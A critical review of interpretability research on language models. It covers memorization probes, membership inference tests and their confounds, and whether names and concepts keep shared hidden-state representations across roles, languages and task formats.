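Rupa and Andy make a similar claim about Pythia-70M, where the last-layer probe scored 0.857 to 0.929 after each of four published methods for removing memorized text. These scores are much weaker evidence than they look because they equal 12 and 13 correct answers out of 14 memorized texts and controls in the seven-text pool. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the best score from layers 2 to 6 reached 0.929 in about 5% of runs.

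### Accuracy below chance

A probe with an accuracy of 0.10 on two equally common classes can be as informative as one with 0.90, because reversing its answers raises its accuracy to 0.90. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy when they want to know whether information remains in a model.

The paper's own method trains a model to bring memorized and control states together along the probe's direction. After Pythia-70M was retrained this way, a new probe on its last layer had an accuracy of 0.000. Reversing the probe's answers gives an accuracy of 1.000, so the method had not erased all trace of the texts, though an auditor who saw only the first figure might conclude that it had.

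The correction also raises the score expected from guessing. With seven texts, an uninformative probe averages 0.656 after correction, which is also the average share of whichever side comes up more often in seven coin tosses. With 30 texts, the average is 0.572. For Mistral-7B, Rupa and Andy report a raw accuracy of 0.417 at two of the layers they had retrained, or 0.583 after correction. Guessing on five texts would average about 0.69 after correction, so this result is not evidence that information about memorization remains at those layers.

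Holding out one text at a time could itself produce a reversal. Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the difference between the hidden states of text *i* and its control, and suppose that retraining has made these differences cancel out across the whole set. Then

$$\sum_{j \ne i} d_j = -d_i$$

For any held-out text *i*, a probe that uses the average difference among the other texts will point in exactly the wrong direction. For example, if three arrows of equal length are 120 degrees apart, any two add up to the opposite of the third. The original differences between the texts would still exist, but they would no longer share a direction. Reversing the probe would then work within this set but might fail on a new passage. Testing the retrained model on texts not used in the retraining would settle the question.

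### A probe based on a reference model

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, deal with predictability more directly. They compare the model with a reference model that knows the same kind of material but has had less exposure to the text in question. For each token they calculate

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t)$$

where both probabilities take the preceding tokens into account. In "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", both models might find "is" easy to predict, so its score would be near 0. If only one had learned the fact, "Mary" would have a high score.

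Calculating these scores requires the reference model, so Zhang and colleagues use them to find directions in the hidden states that can later serve as a probe. The states respond strongly along these directions at high-scoring tokens. Zhang and colleagues find a separate set of directions for changing the output, because they treat recognizing a state and changing what it produces as different tasks. Rupa and Andy's removal experiment supports that distinction.

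The probe is evaluated by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen memorized sequence higher than a randomly chosen non-memorized one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | AUC with 4 directions | AUC with 8 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.783 | 0.811 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.899 | 0.929 |

These scores can't be compared directly with Rupa and Andy's gaps, which are differences between two accuracies. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare them with a paraphrase null or an untrained network. They have good evidence for *ω*, the signal behind the probe. On text that was predictable but absent from the training data, a threshold that caught 90% of memorized cases gave false alarms 16.5% of the time when they used the model's confidence, and none when they used *ω*. This test did not evaluate the hidden-state probe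 itself. The probe's directions hardly changed when they resampled the training data, but they warn that this stability doesn't show that the directions cause memorization or would work on other kinds of text.

### Testing for membership

Researchers use a related test, called membership inference, to try to determine whether a text was in the training data. A text can be in the training data without being memorized, since a model may be unable to reproduce most of the text it was trained on.

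*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a text was in a model's training data, using a system called memTrace. For Pythia-1B, memTrace calculates 2,085 statistics for each text, including how much the hidden states change between layers, how widely attention is spread and how confident the model is at each position. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to separate texts known to be in the training data from texts that were not.

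The main test uses 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set for each type of text. The table compares memTrace with a simple test based on perplexity:

| Type of text | Perplexity, Pythia-1B | memTrace, Pythia-1B | memTrace, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
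| GitHub | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Makhija and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain strong signs of membership even when the output doesn't. This is plausible for Pythia, but the LLaMA results are harder to explain this way. Pythia was trained on the Pile, while they describe LLaMA's training data as a mixture of public sources. That mixture probably includes some of the same Wikipedia articles, but there is no obvious reason why it would include the Pile's training articles and leave out its test articles. If memTrace can still separate the two sets with an AUC of 0.90, it may be detecting a difference between the texts rather than membership.

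Such differences have undermined many earlier tests. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, examined six datasets whose creators had chosen the members and non-members after a model's release. They trained a classifier only on the words in each text, without access to any language model, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. For instance, references to recent events could identify non-members taken from recent Wikipedia articles. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, also separated the groups without using the model, and argued that existing evaluations could not be trusted.

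The Pile's training and test sets should be more alike than groups assembled afterwards. But the benchmark removes non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-token sequences with the training data. When Makhija and colleagues used a stricter limit of 20%, memTrace's AUC for GitHub text and Pythia-1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84. They attribute the increase to a clearer boundary between seen and unseen text. The limit also removes repetitive code only from the non-members, which could make the groups easier to separate even without memorization. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, warns against creating accidental differences of this kind.

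Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor performance of tests based on a model's output. A text that appears only once among billions in the training data may leave little trace, and new texts share so many phrases with training texts that the two are hard to distinguish. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still describes the second problem as an obstacle. But output tests can find a signal under some conditions. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a reference model to sort texts into five levels of difficulty, and measures shifts in probability at tokens where the model makes errors. The average shift was 0.312 for members and 0.041 for non-members among the easiest texts, and 0.279 and 0.005 among the hardest. Differences in difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between members and non-members, though other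 differences between the groups might.

MemTrace also has a weakness as a test of whether a model has seen a text's content. The benchmark includes versions of member texts in which BERT replaced about 15% of the words. When Makhija and colleagues ran the same classifier on these versions, it labelled only 14.6% as members for Wikipedia and Pythia-1B. The classifier might depend on exact wording because that is what the model remembers, or the replacements might have made the texts less natural in a way that affects the statistics the classifier uses.

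Makhija and colleagues do not report results from an untrained network or a classifier that uses only the text. Hartmann and colleagues describe a stronger control, in which a second model is trained on the same data without the relevant text. If a test works on the first model and fails on the second, its success was due to memorization. To apply this to hidden states, researchers could split a set of passages at random and train one model on each half. A probe that detects memorization should then classify each passage differently in the two models, while one that detects a type of text should classify it the same way in both.

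## Is the same name represented alike in a question and in an answer?

Li and colleagues compared hidden states for a parent's name in a question and in an answer. In the second version of their paper, from March 2024, they conclude that states for the same name are no more similar than states for different names. In the third, from June 2024, they conclude that the same concepts are more similar than different ones. Despite these opposite conclusions, the measurements don't conflict, because the third version leaves out the pair of names that scored highest in the second. Together, the measurements suggest that a hidden state depends on both the name and its place in the exchange, but they can't show whether the model has a single representation of the person.

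### What the two versions compared

The comparison uses the celebrity question pairs. For example, Elon Musk's name appears only in a question, as a Context Child. His mother, Maye Musk, is named both in the answer, as the Generated Parent, and in the reversed question, as the Context Parent.

In the second version, Li and colleagues took the last-layer states of LLaMA-2 7B, averaged them over the tokens of each name, and computed the cosine similarity of all three pairs:

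| Pair | Same name? | Same role? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk in a question, Maye Musk in a question | No | Yes | Highest |
| Maye Musk in an answer, Maye Musk in a question | Yes | No | Middle |
| Elon Musk in a question, Maye Musk in an answer | No | No | Lowest |

The representation of the parent's name in a question was closer to that of the child's name in a question than to that of the same parent's name in an answer, so the person's identity was not the main factor in how similar the representations were.

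The third version uses LLaMA-2 13B and reports only the last two pairs. The same name again scores higher than different names, which Li and colleagues take as some indication that memorization influences the representation of names more than context does. The order of these two pairs is the same in both models, so the conclusion changed because the third version drops a comparison, not because the result differed. Li and colleagues don't report whether the two question names also score highest in the 13B model.

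The third version is the better test of whether the name matters, because each pair matches a name in an answer with a name in a question, so only the name differs between pairs. The top two pairs in the second version differ in both name and role, so their order shows only that changing the role lowered the similarity more than changing the name did. Neither version pairs two mentions of the same name in the same role, which would show how similar two mentions of a person can be when only the wording changes.

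### How one representation could produce a low score

A low score for one name in two roles doesn't mean that the model represents the person in two ways. Suppose each state is the sum of a part for the name, with length *n*, and a part for the role, with length *r*. If different names, different roles, and names and roles are all perpendicular to each other, then

$$\cos(\text{different names, same role}) = \frac{r^2}{n^2 + r^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{same name, different roles}) = \frac{n^2}{n^2 + r^2}$$

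If the role part is twice as long as the name part, the similarity is 0.8 between the two question names, 0.2 between the parent's name in its two roles, and 0 between the child's name and the generated answer. Li and colleagues found the same order in the second version, even though the model in this example represents each name in exactly the same way in questions and answers. Subtracting the average question state from the question names and the average answer state from the answer names would remove the role part and raise the similarity of the two mentions of Maye Musk from 0.2 to 1.

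The same order could also occur if the model had two largely separate representations of Maye Musk. The gap between the lower two pairs is evidence that the model represents something about the name alike in the question and in the answer, but that could be only the tokens "Maye" and "Musk", not anything about the person.

### What differs between a question and an answer?

The model's state at a name is the same whether the model wrote "Maye Musk" or a user typed it after the same text. But the text before the name differs between a question and an answer, and the researchers may also have recorded a different kind of state.

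Li and colleagues list prompts with six worked examples, the last of which asks for Aaron Taylor-Johnson's mother, Sarah Johnson. If they used these prompts when they recorded the hidden states, the two question names followed nearly the same text, while the name in the answer also followed a question about the celebrity. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models copy information about an entity to later tokens, in a different form from information about the entity under discussion, so one state can represent both a current entity and a previous one. The previous person would be Sarah Johnson for both question names, but Elon Musk for "Maye Musk" in the answer. This difference alone could make the representations of the question names more alike.

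Prompt and answer states can also differ in how useful they are at a given layer. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 captions. They used a debiased form of CKA to test whether captions of similar-looking images had similar hidden states. Averages over the generated tokens scored 0.410, and averages over the prompt tokens scored 0.184. Averaging improved on the best single token only for the generated text. Prompt states scored best in middle layers, while generated states also scored well in late ones.

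These results are for 128-token continuations, many of which describe the scene in detail, so they may not apply to a two-word answer. But they suggest that using the last layer and averaging over tokens may not treat questions and answers equally.

### Reading a name and predicting it

Researchers often collect hidden states during generation by recording the state at the last position at each step. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) does this, and notes that the recorded state is the one that produced the scores for the next token. For the answer "Maye Musk", this method gives the predicting states, at the colon before the name and at "Maye", whereas the states for the same name in a question are reading states, at "Maye" and "Musk".

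Li and colleagues' description of generation fits this method. If they used it, the recorded positions have fewer tokens in common than the names do. This table assumes that each word is one token:

| Pair | Shared tokens, reading states for the answer | Shared tokens, predicting states for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk and Maye Musk in questions | "Musk" | "Musk" |
| Maye Musk in an answer and in a question | "Maye" and "Musk" | "Maye" |
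| Elon Musk in a question, Maye Musk in an answer | "Musk" | None |

With reading states, shared tokens would favour the two mentions of Maye Musk, so shared tokens couldn't explain why the question names scored highest. With predicting states, the top two pairs have one shared token each and the last pair has none. Shared tokens could then explain why the last pair scored lowest, a result the third version attributes to memorization. The top two pairs would score about the same, and even a small effect of role could put the question names first.

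This is only a rough guide, because the current token has less influence in higher layers, as *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) also found. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the last layer retains the most information about the model's choice of the next and later tokens.

The last layer is therefore a poor place to look for a representation of a person. After "Who is Elon Musk", the state should mostly predict an apostrophe and "s". After "Name a child of Maye Musk", it should predict punctuation, and at the colon before the answer it should predict "Maye". So two states for the same person could differ because different words come next. The states at "Elon" and "Maye" might also look alike because both predict "Musk".

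Earlier layers of the same model do better. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well mentions of each entity cluster together when its name varies. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.3 at layer 0, 0.81 at layer 8, and less than that at layers 16 and 32. They suggest that predicting the next word may interfere with identifying the entity in later layers. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the naming or spacing in computer code and compared Qwen-32B's states before and after. Their similarity also started low, near 0, rose in the middle layers and dropped in the last. Both studies compare reading states with each other, so they support looking at every layer but can't show how a reading state compares with a predicting state.

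### Could models have separate representations for the two roles?

A reading state for "Maye" starts from the token's input embedding, while a predicting state for "Maye" has to match the token's vector in the output step. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that most current models learn these two sets of vectors separately. They conjecture that models also form separate representations of whole entities. On their account, lower layers form one representation of a person when the model reads the name, upper layers form another when it is about to produce the name, and ordinary training doesn't connect the two well.

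Wang and Sun tested this using small transformers and invented facts. When each person was a single unit with its own embedding, the models could usually infer a reversed fact. When each person had a two-token name, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0%, whether or not the input and output embeddings were the same. Wang and Sun then changed the model so that it predicted people in the same representation space it used to recognize their names. It could then infer many reversed facts, though it did worse when more people shared a first or last name.

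This is good evidence that connecting the two roles helps in these small models. It is indirect evidence about LLaMA, because Wang and Sun didn't compare reading and predicting states in a large pretrained model. The low score for the parent's name in its two roles is compatible with the conjecture, but it is also compatible with a representation that simply adds a name part and a role part.

### Shared surnames and averaged tokens

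Elon and Maye Musk are an awkward example because they share a surname. A shared surname makes the states for a parent's name and a child's name more similar when both are reading states. Shared surnames would therefore narrow the gap between same and different names in the third version, and raise the score of the two question names in the second version. The size of the effect depends on how many families in the data share a surname.

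The prompts add to the problem because every answered example in them pairs relatives who share all or part of a surname, such as Chris and Craig Hemsworth. A model could learn from these examples to repeat the question's surname in its answer. One example is the question about Elon Musk's mother, so a model given that question again could copy the answer from a few lines earlier. "Who is Jennifer Lawrence's mother?", which Li and colleagues give as a sample from the dataset, reverses another of the examples. A few such overlaps would hardly affect an average over hundreds of families, but repeating surnames could affect the answers for many of them.

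Averaging over the tokens of a name is probably a smaller problem. The state at "Maye" can't depend on "Musk", so only the state at the last token can represent the whole name, and averaging dilutes it with less specific states. Sakata and colleagues mainly used the last token, but found nearly the same trends when they averaged. The clearest exception was layer 0, where averaging helped group different names for the same entity, probably because it captures more of their spelling. Averaging could matter more for the Generated Parent if its states are predicting states, since the average would then include the state at the colon and leave out the state at the last token of the name.

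### A proposed comparison

A study could separate these explanations by crossing the name with the role. The design below is a proposal, not an experiment that Li and colleagues or anyone else cited here has run. It uses families with different surnames, such as Nicolas Cage and his mother, Joy Vogelsang:

| | Same role | Different roles |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Describe the career of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" | "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and her name as the answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" |
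| Different names | "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Describe the career of Joy Vogelsang" | "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Joy Vogelsang" as the answer to "Who is Nicolas Cage's mother?" |

The same-role column needs two wordings, because identical text would automatically give a similarity of 1. It should also include pairs of answers. The researcher would run each complete exchange through the model and take the reading state at the last token of each name. They would then subtract each layer's mean state over a broad sample of text and compute the similarities at every layer.

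The most informative figure is how much higher the same name scores than different names in each column. If wording made no difference, the earlier example, where the role part is twice as long as the name part, would give scores of 1 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.8 and 0 in the bottom row. The same name would then score 0.2 higher in both columns, although the role has a much larger effect than the name. If the model instead used unrelated name parts in questions and answers, the top-right score would fall to 0, and the same name would have no advantage in the right column.

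Each of the other explanations predicts something that the researcher could check:

| Explanation | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | Replace Joy Vogelsang with Michelle Pfeiffer | The advantage of the same name mostly disappears |
| Reading and predicting states | Use predicting states for the answers | Similarity between questions and answers falls |
| Tuning to the next token | Compare middle and last layers | The effect of role is largest in the last layers |
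| A constant difference between roles | Subtract separate means for questions and answers | The same name becomes much more similar across roles |

The separate means should come from other people's names, so that the names being tested don't influence their own correction. This analysis should supplement the main one rather than replace it, because it removes the average effect of role, which the main analysis is meant to measure.

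Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) crossed two properties in this way before, in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They started with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". For each one, they wrote a passive version with the same meaning, "the author was saved by the lawyer", an active version with the people swapped, "the author saved the lawyer", and two versions with near-synonyms. They compared the sentences' representations at every layer of four models, including LLaMA-2 7B, after standardizing each dimension. Unlike people's ratings of the same sentences, the similarities between representations reflected grammatical structure but not who did what to whom.

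However, Denning and colleagues also found attention heads that reliably distinguished who did what. Overall similarity can therefore miss information that a model has extracted, so a null result for names would need a further test. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) trains vectors that prompt a model to write out an entity's full name from a single hidden state. For that test, a researcher could train such a vector on names in questions and apply it to names in answers. If the model still wrote "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the two states would share a usable representation even if their cosine similarity was low. The test would again need names that share a surname as a control, and the vector would have to work on people who weren't in its training data.

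This would test the third version's claim about memorization only if the researcher also varied what the model had memorized. One way is to supply the correct answer in every exchange and compare parents the model can name unaided with parents it can't. The two groups would need to be similar in fame and name length. If the same name had an equally large advantage in both groups, the similarity would come from reading the name twice, not from having memorized whose parent that person is.

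## Does a concept keep its representation across wordings, formats and languages?

A concept's hidden states change with the wording, format and language of the prompt, but they often share a part that the model can use in all of them. For simple nouns, this part transfers so well between languages that a model translates a noun better from a state averaged over five languages than from a state from one language. It transfers less well when a question changes from open-ended to multiple choice, and one study found no shared part for the concepts "next" and "previous".

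The claim that a model represents "book" in the same way in two prompts can mean different things:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The vectors are identical | Their similarity is close to 1 and far above that of unrelated states |
| The vectors share a component | A direction that identifies the concept in some prompts also identifies it in others |
| The vectors are interchangeable | Copying one in place of the other produces the output expected for that concept |

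Two hidden states that look quite different overall can have the same effect if later layers use only a few directions and the states agree in those. Sharing a large component doesn't make two states interchangeable if later layers also use the parts that differ.

### Moving a concept between translations

Activation patching directly tests whether hidden states are interchangeable. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word to translate. For example, one prompt might end with the German "Buch" (book) to be translated into Italian, and another with the French "citron" (lemon) to be translated into Chinese.

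They began with the state at the end of the German–Italian prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, and copied it to the end of the French–Chinese prompt. They did this at one layer at a time for 200 pairs of prompts, and the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

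At layer 12, the copied state already determines that the answer will be in Italian, but it doesn't yet contain "book". The model therefore takes "lemon" from the French–Chinese prompt and writes "limone", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. The language reaches the end of the prompt at an earlier layer than the concept, so one can change without the other. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite.

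Given this result, the model might have either a single concept of a book that it can express in any language, or a separate concept for each language and a separate procedure for each pair of languages.

To decide between them, the researchers replaced the states at "citron", the word being translated, with the states at "Buch", from a chosen layer upwards. When the replacement started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model gave a very high probability to the Chinese word for "book". Starting later had little effect, because by then the model had already copied the concept from that position to the end of the prompt.

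They then replaced "citron" with an average of the states for "book" in five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a concept part *z<sub>C</sub>* and a language part *z<sub>i</sub>*, the average of *k* states is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

Averaging leaves the concept part intact and shrinks the rest. If all the parts have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, a single state has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the concept part, and the average of five states has 0.91. If the model instead had five unrelated representations of the concept "book", their average would match none of them, and translation should get worse.

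The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability with a state averaged over prompts in different languages than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over different example words with the languages fixed didn't raise the probability, so the improvement seems to come from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained to be multilingual.

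The experiment is good evidence of a shared component, but it doesn't rule out a separate concept for each language. Suppose the model has one procedure for translating German into Chinese, another for Dutch into Chinese, and so on. Each might detect its own language's version of "book" in the average at a fifth of the usual strength, and the five weak signals for the same Chinese word could add up to a strong one. A stricter test would estimate the common part from these five languages and remove it from the state for "book" in a sixth. If translation from the sixth language then failed, the model must have been using that common part.

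A further experiment makes separate concepts less likely. The researchers put the averaged states into a prompt that asks for a definition instead of a translation. Another model then scored how close Llama 2 7B's definitions were in meaning to reference definitions. They scored at least about as high as the definitions Llama 2 7B wrote when given the word directly. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts. A model with separate concepts would need another set of procedures to define each of them.

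These results all concern very simple concepts, and the definition test used words for things people can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that belong mainly to one language, such as "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Function vectors and multiple-choice questions

A model must also represent the task in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it has to work out that the task is to find opposites. Todd and colleagues (2024) introduced function vectors, each intended to capture such a task in a single vector. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested whether the vector for a task stays the same when the format changes.

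To build a function vector, a researcher first records the average output of each attention head over many prompts like the one above. The next step is to run a corrupted prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", in which the examples no longer follow a rule. The researcher replaces one head's output with its recorded average and measures the change in the probability of the right answer:

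$$\mathrm{effect}(a) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{corrupted prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

Here *a* is the head's output and *ā* is its average over the intact prompts. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the head's effect is 0.10. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Opiełka and colleagues used 20 heads for Llama 3.1 8B and 100 for the 70B version. Adding the vector for opposites to a prompt that contains only "fast:" can make a model answer "slow".

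Researchers gave language models tasks such as finding opposites and naming categories ("table → furniture"), each as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions in English. In open questions, the function vectors grouped by concept, even across languages. In multiple-choice questions, the vectors for opposites and categories formed one group, far from the vectors for open questions about either concept. Function vectors therefore depend heavily on the kind of response the model has to give, which in multiple-choice questions is a letter copied from the prompt.

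The researchers suspected that the method was picking the wrong heads, so they repeated the selection for opposites using all three presentations, but 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. They then chose heads based on how the heads represent the prompts, regardless of their effect on the answer. For each head, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the similarities between its outputs with a table that has 1 for pairs of prompts sharing a concept and 0 for all others. They call the sum of the top three heads' average outputs a concept vector.

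Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different concepts were less similar. Some of this grouping comes from the method, which selects attention heads that group prompts by concept. The vectors can also represent the correct concept when the model's answer is wrong, so a model may fail at a task that it represents correctly.

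A better test is whether the vectors can change what a model does. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks, so that "indoor" leads to "outdoor" but "noise" leads to its French translation, "bruit". For a new word such as "export", the model could reasonably give either the opposite or the translation. They added a vector for opposites to the hidden states and measured how often the model gave the opposite:

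| Source of the vector | Result |
|---|---|
| Open questions in English | Both kinds of vector worked, function vectors better |
| Open questions in French | Both worked, concept vectors better |
| Multiple-choice questions | Neither did much better than no vector |

The multiple-choice vectors are a clear example of states that share a large component but are not interchangeable. The researchers suggest that a similarity of 0.8 is enough for a vector to work elsewhere, but 0.7 is not. Two cases are weak evidence for such a threshold, and which part of the vector differs may matter more than how much of it differs. A small difference in a direction that later layers depend on could make a vector useless.

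Concept vectors also had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. The formatting details that make function vectors less general seem to help the model produce an answer.

The researchers found no head that grouped "next" and "previous" prompts by concept across different kinds of sequence. The highest correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for concepts like opposites. Yet the 70B model was 98% accurate on familiar lists, such as days of the week, and 62% accurate when finding the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence. It could apparently answer many of these questions without a general concept of "next".

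Opiełka and colleagues link this to the model's poor performance on letter puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with a slightly shuffled one and zero with heavily shuffled ones. This pattern would be expected from a model that has memorized the order of the alphabet, but the test used only 20 prompts per alphabet. They also acknowledge that the model might represent "next" in a nonlinear form that their method can't detect.

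### How context moves a word's representation

If a change of wording moved every concept by the same vector, researchers could subtract that vector and recover the same state in each prompt. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this on about 1,000 English words in 23 models. They placed each word at the end of a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", and at the end of five others that draw attention to its category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. They then calculated how far and in what direction the word's state had moved:

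$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0)$$

Here *r*(*w*, *τ*<sub>0</sub>) is the state of the word *w* in the neutral sentence, and *r*(*w*, *τ*) is its state in one of the other sentences.

The words' representations moved in different directions and by different amounts. The single direction that best captured this variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. Hu and colleagues conclude that context doesn't simply shift concepts around a stable vector.

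Much of the movement is still shared across words. The researchers report an average squared angle between each word's movement and the mean direction of 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. Movements in random directions would give a typical angle of about 90 degrees. At the reported angles, roughly 40% to 60% of the squared length of a typical movement lies along the mean direction. Subtracting an average shift would therefore remove much of the effect of a new wording but leave a large word-specific part.

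The remaining differences correlate with properties of the words. Concrete words tended to stay closer to the mean direction than abstract ones, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. These relationships were consistent across four models but weak, explaining at most 17% of the variation in the rankings.

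Using one model to predict how words move in another gives better evidence of organization. For each word left out of the training set, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to find which other words moved in similar directions. They then predicted the word's movement in a second model by averaging those other words' movements there, giving closer matches more weight. In all three target models, these predictions were clearly better than predictions made with the weights shuffled. So words that a context moves in similar directions in one model can also move in similar directions in another, even though the two models' vectors are not directly comparable.

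This also limits how well a representation can be described as the sum of a concept part and a language part. If the sum were exact, changing the language would move every word's representation by the same vector. Hu and colleagues studied changes of emphasis within English, not changes of language, but their results suggest that the concept and its context probably also interact.

### A reusable direction in a changing task

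A direction can be useful across many inputs even if it is not identical in each. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models a game with four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". The model sees a word, chooses left or right, and is told whether it won money. Occasionally, the correct response to every word reverses without warning. A model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on each one before correcting it, but a model that represents the underlying rule can correct its other answers after a single mistake.

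"Context" in this study means the hidden rule in force, not the wording of the prompt. The researchers tested whether a change of rule moves the hidden state in the same direction for every word. If *d<sub>a</sub>* is the difference between the states for word *a* under the two rules, the parallelism score is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \mathrm{mean}_{a \ne b}\; \cos(d_a, d_b)$$

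They also trained a classifier to identify the rule from the states for two of the words and tested it on the other two. These are the results for Llama and Qwen models, averaged over sessions in which the model did or did not correct its other answers after one mistake:

| Measure | Corrected its other answers | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the words used in training | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| Accuracy on new words | 0.850 | 0.754 |
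| Parallelism score | 0.495 | 0.407 |

A cosine of 0.495 is an angle of about 60 degrees, so the "stimulus-invariant axis" that Zeng and Wang describe differs considerably from word to word. The classifier still works on new words because the directions overlap. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but a classifier that uses the first dimension works for both.

The researchers also trained the models to make these directions more parallel, which raised the share of sessions in which a model corrected its other answers from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training the middle or higher layers raised accuracy after a rule change by 17 to 21 percentage points, while training the lower layers raised it by 5, which was not statistically significant. These results suggest that shared directions help models apply a rule to new cases. But the training grouped states by the hidden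 rule, so it may have taught the models to keep track of the rule as well as to represent it more consistently.

### From a description to a concept

Descriptions are a harder test of reuse across wordings than repeated words, because two descriptions of the same thing may share no important words. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" both describe the moon. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions like these and asked for the word. Its accuracy was 79.5% after one example description paired with its word, and 89.5% after 24 such pairs.

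They also tested whether the model was just looking up descriptions in the prompt. When the only example paired the queried description with a false label, such as a random string, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead. A process that only matched strings would have kept returning the false label, since the prompt still contained an exact match.

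The model was also more accurate when the relationships between concepts were closer to those formed after 120 examples, with a correlation of 0.976. Like other RSA results, this is not evidence that the vectors are identical or interchangeable.

Xu and colleagues also used predicting states, so two descriptions of the moon could have similar states only because both lead to the word "moon". But similarities between the states for different concepts had a correlation of 0.776 with human ratings of word similarity, compared with 0.464 for FastText's fixed word vectors. The states therefore seem to contain more information about meaning than those vectors.

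### One vector in many questions

If a model has a reusable concept of France, replacing it with the concept of China should change the model's answer to any question about France. Anthropic tested this, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

The method is a refinement of the logit lens. The model's output step may not fit an earlier layer's states, so the new method first measures how a small change in the state *h* at layer *l* and position *t* affects the final state at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

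$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\, t'}}{\partial h_{l,\, t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving a state along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to output "France", immediately or later.

To replace France with China, the researchers measured how strongly each hidden state pointed along the France and China directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. When they made the same swap in prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", the model answered with the capital and language of China.

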